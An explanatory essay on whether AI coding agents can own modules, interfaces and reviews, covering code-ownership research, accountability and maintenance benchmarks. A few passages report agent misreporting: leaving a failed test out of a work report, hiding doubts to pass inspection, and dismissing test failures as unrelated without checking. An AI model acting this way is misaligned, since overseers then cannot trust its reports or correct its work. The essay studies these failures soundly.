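# Whether AI agents can own modules, interfaces and reviews in an engineering team

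## How engineering teams divide understanding among people

In a team with distributed understanding, no member understands the whole system, but each part has a member who understands it, and the others know whom to ask. Makers of aircraft, processors and operating systems all depend on this. Software teams, which supply most of the evidence, arrange it by giving engineers standing duties. One engineer owns a part of the program, another is responsible for the interface between two parts, and colleagues review each change before it takes effect. Since 2025, some companies have handed much of their coding to AI agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to carry out a task over many steps. A standing duty involves more than writing code, and whether an agent can hold one depends on what engineers use these duties for.

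One reason engineering teams use modules, interfaces and reviews is the size of their software. A lecturer at the University of Washington (2011) put Windows at 5,000 binaries (files of compiled code), a million functions and 100 million lines. Someone who read one line a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about fourteen years to read it once, and by then colleagues would have rewritten a good part of it. Reading the code would also be the smaller part of understanding it if the computer scientist Peter Naur was right that the theory of a program is in its programmers' minds and not in its text.

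### Modules that hide their design

Teams usually make such a system manageable by dividing it into modules, parts they can change largely independently of each other. The hard part is deciding where to divide it. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) divides one small program in two ways. The program reads lines of text and prints an alphabetical index that lists each line once for every word in it, rotated so that word comes first.

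The conventional division followed the order of processing. One module read the text, the next made the rotated copies, the next sorted them, and the last printed them. All of them worked directly on the same tables in memory, so if the programmers later chose to store the text differently, they had to change every module.

Parnas made the other division by listing the design decisions that were likely to change and giving each one its own module. Only one module now contained the storage format. The rest obtained the text by calling its functions, such as one that returns a given character of a given word in a given line. The same change of format then required changing only that module. The other modules could rely only on its interface, which specified its inputs, outputs, behaviour, timing and errors.

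Parnas claimed that dividing a program well shortens development time, because groups can work separately, makes the program more flexible, and makes it easier to understand, because an engineer can study one module at a time. He described a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", so from early on dividing the program also meant dividing people's work. The drawback is that outsiders mostly do not know how a module works inside, because they do not need to, so when something inside it fails they depend on whoever does know.

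### Knowing whom to ask

In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for the individual memories of a group's members together with a shared directory of who knows what. New information goes to the member who covers that subject, and the others need to remember only whom to ask for it.

*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) tested the idea on 118 people who had been dating for at least three months. Some did a memory task with their own partner and others with a stranger from another couple. The experimenters told some pairs which person should remember which category (food for one, history for the other) and gave the other pairs no such instructions. Couples remembered more than strangers when no categories were assigned but less when they were, presumably because the assigned division conflicted with one the couples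 already had.

A newcomer to an engineering team is in the same position as the strangers in the experiment, and large teams do roughly what the experimenters did by writing down who is responsible for what. Many software projects keep a file, often named CODEOWNERS, that lists who must approve changes to which parts of the code. The list can go stale, and may name an engineer who has left or one who has never read the files beside her name. People can then still look up an owner, but they won't find someone on the team who understands the code.

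### Owners, interface owners and reviewers

A role is a standing assignment of duties and authority rather than a single task. An online shop can illustrate the three roles that matter here.

One engineer owns the module that e-mails receipts. If customers get two receipts for one purchase, the complaint goes to her. A colleague who wants to know what the module does when the mail server is down asks her too. If another team wants to add advertisements to the receipts, she decides whether to accept the change.

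An interface owner is responsible for the behavior that other modules rely on from one module. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, give an example that fits the same shop. Each order has the status "active" or "cancelled", and "cancelled" covers both customers who changed their minds and payments that missed the deadline. The shop wants a separate status, "expired", for the late payments. The code change is one more value and a few extra branches, but somebody has to decide what happens when a payment succeeds after the deadline, what older client software should do with a status it can't handle, and whether the two kinds of cancellation can be distinguished in old records. Wang and Liu point out that two agents working in parallel from different versions of the status definition can each write code that is correct on its own but fails when combined.

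A reviewer reads a colleague's change before it enters the shared code. Suppose a change speeds up the checkout page by removing a second look-up of the price. The reviewer remembers that the second look-up catches prices that changed while the customer was shopping, and asks her colleague to restore it. It matters who reviews each change because she could not have learned this from the change itself.

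In a conventional team a person holds each of these roles, and that person is also accountable for the result.

### Evidence that ownership matters

The best-known test comes from Microsoft. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan, Murphy and colleagues (2011) calculated each developer's share of the changes to each binary in Windows Vista and Windows 7. They counted developers with less than 5% as minor contributors and used the most active developer's share to measure the strength of ownership. They then compared these figures with the faults engineers found before release and the failures users met afterwards.

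Binaries with many minor contributors had more of both, while those in which one developer had made a large share of the changes had fewer. The link with minor contributors remained after Bird and colleagues controlled for each binary's size, complexity and amount of change. They also tested an existing method that predicts faults from the network of who has worked on what. Its predictions became much worse when they removed minor contributions from the network, so a good deal of its predictive power came from those contributions.

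Minor contributors to a binary were often main developers of another binary that depended on it, and they changed the first to get what they needed. Bird and colleagues therefore recommended that teams review minor contributors' changes with extra care, and that would-be contributors first talk to the developers who know the binary, because the owner's knowledge is useful even when someone else writes the code.

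These findings are all correlations, and a binary may draw in outside developers because it is already failing. It is also unclear how widely the result applies. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, repeated the analysis on seven open-source Java projects to see whether avoiding minor developers was a general law. Microsoft researchers wrote in *Code Ownership and Software Quality* that the result had raised doubts about the whole idea. They then tested four of the company's major products at the level of files and directories, since a team can seldom reorganise its binaries around their owners, and again found that ownership correlated with quality. A related analysis of Windows Vista, *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, used eight measures of organisational complexity, including the number of developers on a component and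 their distance from each other in the company. These measures also predicted which binaries were prone to fail. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for large commercial teams and weak for volunteer projects, where people divide the work differently.

Strong ownership also carries a risk, measured by the truck factor: the smallest number of people who could leave, or be hit by a truck, before nobody understands some part of the system. If two engineers understand the receipts module and only one understands payments, the shop has a truck factor of one. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino and colleagues, 2016) estimated the number for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The researchers identified each file's main authors from the record of changes, then removed the busiest authors one by one until more than half of the files had no main author left.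 In 65% of the projects, removing one or two people was enough. When the researchers asked the projects' developers, 84% of the valid answers agreed at least partly with the list of main authors, but only 53% with the truck factor itself. The threshold of half the files is also lenient, because losing everyone who understands one important module can stop a project. Using that measure could only lower the estimates.

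These studies support both concentrating the work on a module among a few people, to avoid faults, and spreading it more widely, to survive departures. The two approaches conflict, so teams usually compromise on one owner plus a deputy or regular reviewer who knows the module nearly as well.

The studies all use the record of who changed the code as a stand-in for who understands it. That was reasonable when a person had to work out a change in order to write it. But an engineer who has an agent write a module may be recorded as its main author without having read it closely, and a truck factor computed from that record would be too high.

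### Agents, sessions and pull requests

A language model by itself produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it search a project's files, edit them, run the tests, look at the results and try again. A programmer may give it a sentence or a page of instructions and come back hours later.

One limit that matters when comparing an agent with a human specialist is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly ten tokens per line of code, a window of a million tokens holds about 100,000 lines, or a thousandth of Windows at the size given above. An agent can search a system as large as Windows and read parts of it, but like a person, it cannot hold the whole system at once, so the reasons for dividing the system into modules still apply.

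The other limit is the session, one continuous run of an agent. When a session ends, the agent loses whatever it has worked out about a module unless it or someone else has written it down. The notes, instruction files and databases that carry this knowledge into the next session make up the project memory. A human owner can remember what she learned the day before without such records.

Most teams change shared code through pull requests (Meta calls them diffs). The engineer or agent works on a separate copy, then submits the proposed change with a description of what it does and why. Automated tests run on it. A reviewer reads it, asks questions, may require corrections, and approves or rejects it. After approval, somebody merges it into the code everyone else builds on. An agent can be the author of the change or its reviewer.

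### How much of the work agents already do

Agents already write most of the code at the companies that build the models. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a first version of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely by directing Claude and reviewing its output. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

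Two examples in the same essay suggest how this affects understanding. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a human four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Another employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's remark, but it closely describes a component that no longer has someone who understands it.

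Newer figures are higher. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the November version of the prospectus for its share sale, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, and that the daily volume per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) also notes that Anthropic does not define a contribution or say how much of the code goes into use without human corrections, and that it admits no outsider has verified several of its operating metrics.

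Elsewhere the shares have been much lower. Fortune (2026) cited about 30% at Microsoft, as of April 2025, and about 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the United States. Both figures are old, and the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to an Anthropic analysis of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

The amount of code an agent writes does not show how much of the work it directs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a measure of AI's role in directing work that Anthropic also published in September 2026. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, where the AI "leads", a person states the goal in general terms and keeps watch while the AI does most of the task itself. Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August,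 up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. Its own models made the ratings from internal documents and Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

An outside review reached a similar conclusion but was more cautious about autonomy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and adds that Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic removed most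 of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more on trust than usual.

By August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. The company had some 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Infobae, or nearly six agents per employee, including non-engineers. An automated monitor checked every action these agents took before it took effect, and a separate system passed about 50 cases a week to humans. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it.

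## What a role holder does, and whether an agent can answer for the work

The table divides the roles of owner, interface owner and reviewer into seven functions, with examples from the work of the engineer who owns the online shop's receipts module. An agent may perform some functions well and others poorly, so each function needs its own test.

| Function | What the owner of the receipts module does | What would count as an agent doing it |
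|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | She stops the module sending two receipts for one purchase. | Its change cures the fault, passes tests that somebody else wrote and breaks nothing later. |
| Staying current | She knows that a colleague replaced the mail server last week. | In a new session, it describes the module as it is today. |
| Explaining why things are as they are | She says why the module waits ten seconds for the mail server before sending a receipt again. | It gives the real reason and points to a record of it. |
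| Predicting the effects of a change | She warns that longer receipt numbers will break the accountants' spreadsheet. | It names the effects in advance, and they occur. |
| Refusing bad changes | She turns down a change that would write customers' addresses to a log file. | It blocks bad changes, even when the author insists, and lets good ones through. |
| Saying what one does not know | She admits that she has never tried the module with Japanese addresses. | It is right about as often as its stated confidence implies, and it passes on what it cannot judge. |
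| Bearing the consequences | She explains a failure to her manager and may lose the module or her job. | No test of the agent's abilities would settle this. |

A team can test the first six by comparing what the agent does with the facts. Explanations need the most careful test. Suppose a developer chose a ten-second wait because the mail server of the time never took longer than eight seconds to confirm a message. An agent that sees only the code can think of several sensible reasons for the wait and may present one of them as the actual reason. The test should include decisions whose reasons nobody recorded, where the right answer is that the agent does not know. Predictions are easier to mark, as long as the agent makes them before the team makes the change. A test of refusals has to include good changes, or an agent that rejected everything would pass. To refuse a change, the agent also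 needs permission to block a merge, because otherwise it can only give an opinion.

These functions require honesty as well as capability. An agent may notice that a test failed and leave this out of its work report, which is its account of what it did, checked and achieved. Testers therefore have to judge the code and also compare the report with what happened.

Bearing the consequences is different because it depends on standing, the position of someone from whom others can demand things. A careless owner faces sanctions, such as losing a promotion or her job, and she or her employer may be liable for damages. She also has a duty to explain what happened. People expect an explanation when a computer system fails, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, and the more complex the system, the harder it is to say who was responsible.

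An agent can write such an account, perhaps a very good one, but it has no wages or licence to lose and no money to pay damages. The team can protect itself from further errors by withdrawing the agent's permissions or switching to another model, but that doesn't make anyone answer for the error that already happened. Better test scores would not change this, although a change in the law might. Legislators have given companies, which aren't human either, the standing to own money, sign contracts and lose lawsuits.

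The word "responsible" blurs the distinction. The chapter *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* separates causal, moral and role responsibility. An agent that wrote the faulty line is causally responsible for the second receipt, as a frozen pipe is for a flood. A team can also give the agent a role with duties. Moral responsibility is a separate question, because it depends on whether anyone can fairly blame the agent.

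*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2023) reproduces a 1979 IBM slide with the argument that because "a computer can never be held accountable", it must never make a management decision. This follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Most current arrangements for coding agents don't require this, since the agent makes many decisions and a person answers for them.

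### What researchers, developers and providers expect

Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that an agent should be called an AI software engineer only if it can take on the responsibilities of real engineering practice as an accountable member of a team. They set four conditions: the agent must handle tasks beyond coding, such as requirements and design; plan and use tools; fit into a human team, which includes taking feedback and negotiating; and respect human values, justify its decisions and support accountability and oversight.

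An agent could meet all four conditions without being accountable. To support accountability, it has to justify what it did and leave a trail that others can follow, so that a human can answer for the result. On that reading, the definition requires an agent to perform the six testable functions, and people bear the consequences. The definition is a proposal, and Aleti and colleagues do not test whether any existing agent satisfies it.

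Since nobody can read everything that agents produce, they also propose that developers inspect the evidence for relying on a piece of work, such as how it meets the requirements, what the agent assumed and where it was unsure. This saves time only if the agent discloses those things truthfully, but an agent would pass the inspection more easily if it hid its doubts.

Working programmers are stricter about accountability. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) began by analysing what four well-known programmers wrote in 2025 about their use of agents. All four kept ownership of the outcome, but they meant different things by it. Armin Ronacher reviewed every line and judged it as if he had written it. Simon Willison held that developers must deliver code they have proved to work, and that leaving the proof to reviewers is a dereliction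 of duty. Mitchell Hashimoto insisted on a thorough manual review before release, and removed any bug fix by an agent that he did not understand. Peter Steinberger no longer read most of the code, and usually found it enough to know where the components were and how the system fitted together.

Ververs and colleagues sorted these habits with a RACI matrix, a management table that lists for each task who does it ("responsible"), who answers for it ("accountable"), whom to consult and whom to inform. Agents appeared under every heading except "accountable".

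The researchers then surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and kept 242 usable responses, 171 of them from people who used agents at least monthly. They asked who should do each of 19 activities. The table gives some of the agent users' answers.

| Activity | Mainly or only the human | About equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
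| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Building one's own understanding of a field or an unfamiliar codebase | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Writing the code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Tracing how parts of the code work | 7% | 23% | 70% |

If an agent's code is defective, 90% of users and 94% of non-users thought the developer who used the agent should be just as accountable as if she had written the code herself. Yet about half of the users would have the agent do at least an equal share of the work of understanding the code, though some of them may only have meant that agents explain code well. The percentages are rough because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and 63% of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany.

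Tool providers put much the same division into their contracts. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 documents that govern the use of nine coding tools. The documents generally give users the rights in the code and the responsibility for checking it. OpenAI requires users to evaluate the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub requires users of its Copilot assistant to make sure that the suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights. Anthropic's consumer terms state that people use the service solely at their own risk, and cap the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater. Replit requires users to indemnify it, meaning they must cover any loss it suffers from their use of the platform. OpenAI offers to indemnify some business customers, but not if they switched off or ignored the relevant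 safety features.

Treude objects that such terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of a tool, however much the agent decided for itself. That was reasonable when the tool completed a line as the programmer typed. For agents, he suggests recording separately who is responsible for starting an action, approving the plan, carrying it out and merging the result. The terms also divide losses between the provider and its customer, which is often a company, so the company still has to decide which of its engineers answers for the receipts module.

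The Linux kernel project requires a named person to answer for AI-generated code. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to a change, which certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line, because only a human can legally make that certification. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

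Under the same rules, an agent that hunts for bugs should try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix and verify that it works. If it could not build or test the fix, it must say so explicitly. It must never send anything itself. A person decides whether to submit the result and bears the consequences.

A signature would mean little if the signer did not understand the work, so the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells contributors not to submit anything they do not understand and cannot defend. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, may ask for a fuller explanation to make sure the submitter knows how the code works. The rules grew out of a 2025 meeting where maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable, but according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings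 Attached* (2026), the developer who promised to write them down did not commit to enforcing them.

### The responsibility gap

These arrangements assume that some human can fairly be accountable for what an agent does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, denied that this is always so. His argument, which concerns machines that learn, runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for something only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
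2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator answers for what it does within that specification and the manufacturer for anything outside it. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
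4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.
5. People will not give up such machines, so these cases will become more common.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its settings since delivery. Matthias acknowledged that accidents for which nobody is to blame are not new, and societies share their cost through taxes and insurance. But he feared that learning machines would make such accidents common enough to threaten both the law of liability and ordinary moral judgement.

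Coding agents fit the third premise only loosely. The model behind an agent usually stays the same while the agent works on a team's code, although the agent's project memory changes. The agent's behaviour is still hard to predict, as Ververs and colleagues also point out, so a weaker form of the premise can hold.

The bigger difference is that code in a pull request takes effect only after somebody merges it, whereas the executive was stranded before anybody could intervene. A competent person who reads and tests the code before merging it has both the knowledge and the choice that the first premise requires. Matthias considered this solution in a footnote and called it trivial. He was discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, and he wrote that nobody would need such machines if an expert could check every one.

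That does not hold for software, where agents are useful because they save the time of experts who are available. But his objection applies again once agents write more than the experts can read, which is the bottleneck Anthropic expects. It also applies to commands an agent runs directly on a live system, because these take effect immediately.

Another reply is that the person who gives the agent its role answers for what it does there, even if nobody reads every change. She may be unable to predict a particular line of code, but she knows that agents make mistakes. She could have kept the agent away from payments, required more tests or given the module to a colleague, so she had control over the assignment in Matthias's sense. Matthias allowed for something similar when he wrote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. He called this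 "a different point" because it concerns the decision to sell the lifts rather than what a particular lift did.

For an engineering team, the decision to use the agent usually matters most. If the shop sends ten thousand people a second receipt, its managers can find out who let an agent change the module without a test for duplicates. A gap in responsibility remains when the person who assigned the role took every sensible precaution and the agent still did something nobody could have foreseen. The shop can still refund its customers, because a company can agree to pay for accidents that were nobody's fault. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. Under the terms Treude studied, providers leave most of the responsibility with their customers.

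### Blame without control

The reply works less well if one person assigns the role and another takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage, including cases involving the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner. She found that responsibility could fall on a human who had only limited control over the system, and called that position a moral crumple zone. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, while the nearest human takes the blame.

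Elish also doubted the promise that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. The announcement of one of her talks, University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, contrasts this promise with the more complicated way people and machines share control in practice.

An engineering team can create such a position without intending to. Suppose a manager assigns the receipts module to an agent and tells an engineer to approve its changes. Forty arrive each day and she has six hours to review them, or nine minutes each. If she takes longer, the team misses its targets. When a faulty change gets through, the record includes her approval but not the time limit. She had some control, since she could have refused that change, but the manager's decision left her too little time to examine all forty properly.

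The wording of the survey question about accountability leaves out this difficulty, since "the developer who used the agent" implies that she chose to use it. Ververs and colleagues expect that in some teams agents will dominate the whole process and developers will no longer choose individually whether to use them. In those teams, the developer who submits the code did not assign the agent its role, and she can fairly answer only for what she was able to check and refuse. The kernel's rule that people should not submit changes they do not understand avoids some of this unfairness. A company that wants to protect its engineers in the same way has to accept that some changes will be delayed.

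### When the agent explains the module better

Suppose now that the agent has maintained the receipts module for a year and the engineer is accountable for it. One night customers start getting two receipts again. The agent reports that the module resends a message if the mail server has not confirmed it within ten seconds, and points to a note where a former colleague explained that limit. It adds that the new server takes twelve seconds, so every purchase will produce a duplicate until somebody changes the limit. The engineer knows what the module is for but could not have explained the rest.

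Colleagues who want to understand the module should ask the agent, since it explains the module and predicts its behavior better than the engineer does. If they act on an explanation that turns out to be wrong, and thousands more customers complain, the engineer will have to tell the manager why the shop relied on it.

Her position differs from that of a senior manager. A head of engineering is also accountable for dozens of modules she could not explain, and she depends on the specialists who can. But those specialists answer to her and have their own jobs and reputations at stake. Once an agent replaces the specialist, the only one who understands the module has no job or reputation to lose.

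If sanctions serve only to make people careful, training and testing might eventually make an agent equally careful without them. But a customer who wants compensation still needs a person or a company to claim it from.

The engineer needs a way to check the agent's explanation other than asking it again, though she doesn't need all the information the agent has. She can make a test server confirm messages after nine seconds and then after twelve, and count the receipts. If she does that and reads the former colleague's note, she will understand this part of the module by morning, much as Hashimoto studies an agent's fix before he keeps it. Only forwarding the agent's answer would not satisfy a kernel maintainer, who would ask her to explain the code to find out whether she understands it. If she lacks the time or skill to check, she is in Elish's crumple zone, and the company should either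 restrict what the agent may change or make the manager who decided to skip the checks accountable for the module.

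## Maintaining a module over many changes

Stopping the receipts module from sending duplicates is one task, but the module's owner is also responsible for the changes that come later. Next month the shop wants receipts in a second currency, and after that it replaces the mail server again. Each change has to do what the shop asked for, keep what already worked working, and leave code that somebody can change again. A test of a single fix covers the first requirement and part of the second. The third can be judged only when someone tries to make the next change.

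SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents, covers single fixes. An agent receives a problem reported in an open-source project and the code as human developers left it, and hidden tests check its fix once. In several newer benchmarks, agents must build on their own earlier work.

### Benchmarks with successive changes

The first step was to make the tasks larger. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the notes for a project's next release and had them make all the changes at once, in 21 files on average. The best of 18 models, gpt-5.4, completed 25% of the 48 tasks. gpt-5.2 scored 72.8% on a checked subset of SWE-bench but 22.9% on *SWE-EVO*. These results show that agents have trouble with large changes, but the benchmark does not test a series of changes, because the agent never returns to its work after a release.

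*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program from nothing and then extend it several times. The specifications described only outward behaviour, so each agent chose its own design and had to build later changes on it. One program searched Python files at first and later had to handle JavaScript and C++, so any agent that had hard-coded Python rules throughout had to rewrite a lot of code. None of the 15 models got through any of the 36 problems without a failure. The best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints, or 28.1% not counting tests from earlier checkpoints. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of successive package upgrades, classes the *SlopCodeBench* task as closer to building new software than to maintaining a mature project.

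*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents mature projects to develop toward a version that the human developers had reached 233 days later on average. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent read the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and the other carried them out. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the 100 tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

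Newer models have since replaced many of those tested in these three studies. Three papers from 2026 provide more recent evidence: *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues), *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta). In each of the 2026 papers, the agent continued from its own code, whether or not that code was right, and got no feedback on how it had done.

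| | SWE-Maintain (Pan and colleagues) | FeatureArc (Wang and colleagues) | BOBA-Bench (Cuadron and Gupta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 100, of 3 changes each | 73 features, built in 2 to 10 stages | 280, of 20 requests each |
| Agent's session | New for each change | One throughout | New for each request |
| Average success on one change | About 43% (the first) | 62.7% (the first) | 95% (each on its own) |
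| Average success on the whole sequence | About 15% | 28.5% | 51% |
| Best result on the whole sequence | 24%, OpenHands with GPT-5.6-Luna | 49.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

In each column, success is much lower over the whole sequence than on a single change. The columns can't be compared with each other, because the tasks differ in size and Pan and colleagues used two smaller models.

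BOBA-Bench is the most detailed study, though it covers only Python and many of its projects are small. A language model wrote the specifications. Another model re-examined doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it, so some failures are probably due to the benchmark itself. The 51% figure counts any sequence whose final code passes every test, even if earlier steps failed. Fewer than 40% of attempts reached that point without a failure.

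### Where agents fail in the maintenance cycle

Maintenance runs in a cycle. A request arrives, and the owner finds the relevant code, changes it, tests the change and releases it. Users then report faults, which become new requests.

Agents sometimes misread the request. Le and colleagues found that this was the more common failure among stronger models, while weaker ones had trouble with tools and syntax. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which an agent had written tests for every requirement and passed them, yet failed the hidden tests. In 34 of these stages, the first expectation the agent missed was stated explicitly in a specification it had received. Requests can also be incomplete. In Wang and Liu's example of the "expired" order status, someone also has to decide what happens to refunds already in progress and when the sales statistics adopt the new meaning. A human owner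 would ask about these details, but the benchmarks don't provide anyone for agents to ask.

Agents are even worse at diagnosing their own faults. In the FeatureArc runs, they failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so the main difficulty was finding the error.

Agents often break something else when they make a requested change. Cuadron and Gupta had a model label the causes of failure, and for every agent the most common first failure in a sequence was damage to behaviour unrelated to the request. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to alter some decorators, which are wrappers that add behaviour to a function. It searched the project's history for earlier promises about them, saw that they had "only just" appeared in the latest commit, and concluded it was free to redesign them. Each request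 began a new session, so it did not remember making that commit itself for an earlier request. The redesign broke two of the earlier request's tests.

Wang and colleagues found that later work broke the feature much less often, in 7.3% of runs in which every stage had passed its own tests. Their agents kept one session throughout, which may have helped, but their features also averaged 3.6 stages, compared with 20 requests in BOBA-Bench, so there were fewer chances to break anything.

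In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, hardly less than the 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement tends to write the same misunderstanding into its tests, and may then report the work as complete. Failing tests did not help much either. In FeatureArc, agents dismissed 321 of 367 final test failures as unrelated or older than their change, but in only 23 of those cases had they run the same test on the earlier code to check.

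None of these benchmarks includes a release to real users, with old client software and live payments, so they leave out the step at which a mistake has serious consequences. Cuadron and Gupta did test a simple fault report. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance at a repair. Average success on whole sequences rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke other things more often. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message three times, so a customer's report of a specific fault, such as getting two receipts, is more useful to an agent than a report that the shop is broken.

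### Whether the code gets harder to change

A module can pass all its tests and still get worse to work on. Orlanski and colleagues measured this as structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They gave each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is the weight of all functions with more than 10 such paths, divided by the weight of all functions. It rises when a programmer keeps adding special cases to one function instead of splitting it up. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

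Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 open-source Python projects. It averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects. Agents told to avoid bloated code started with cleaner code, but in most cases it then deteriorated at about the same rate as without the instructions. Chen and colleagues similarly found that code from 15 of their 20 models followed naming and layout conventions better than the human developers' code did, but that code from all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity.

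These figures describe the code but don't show that it was harder to change. Pan and colleagues tested that directly by giving an agent the same task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. When agents started from their own code, the share of tasks they solved was 5.6 percentage points lower, mostly because 68% of those starting versions already failed tests from earlier changes. When the agent's code passed those tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code, within the margin of error. In a similar comparison with stronger models, Cuadron and Gupta found an average disadvantage of one percentage point.

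Over three to twenty changes, undetected faults do far more harm than untidy code, though that may not hold over several years. The changes in Pan and colleagues' study were also small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' version. An agent may also cope with a 240-line function that a human finds hard to follow.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each change to the receipts module is right with probability 0.98 and errors are independent. The probability that 50 changes in a row are all right is

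0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

If a reviewer catches 80% of the faults and the author corrects them, the error rate per change falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the result is

0.996^50 ≈ 0.82.

Results from BOBA-Bench roughly match this kind of calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 failed about 2.8% of requests when it had not yet failed in the sequence. At that rate, it would complete 57% of 20-request sequences without a failure, and on the first attempt it completed 56%. The predictions for the other models were also at most three percentage points too high. At the same rate, Opus 5.5 would complete 50 requests without a failure about 24% of the time, though nobody has tested sequences that long.

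The calculation works for a clean record because it stops at the first fault, after which errors are no longer independent. Agents in BOBA-Bench failed about twice as often when they built on broken code, partly because hard requests tend to follow one another. To control for this, Cuadron and Gupta gave three of the models the same requests on the developers' code, and the models failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. A fault rate of 2 per cent over 50 changes gives one fault on average, but if the first fault makes others more likely, a module that has one will often have several.

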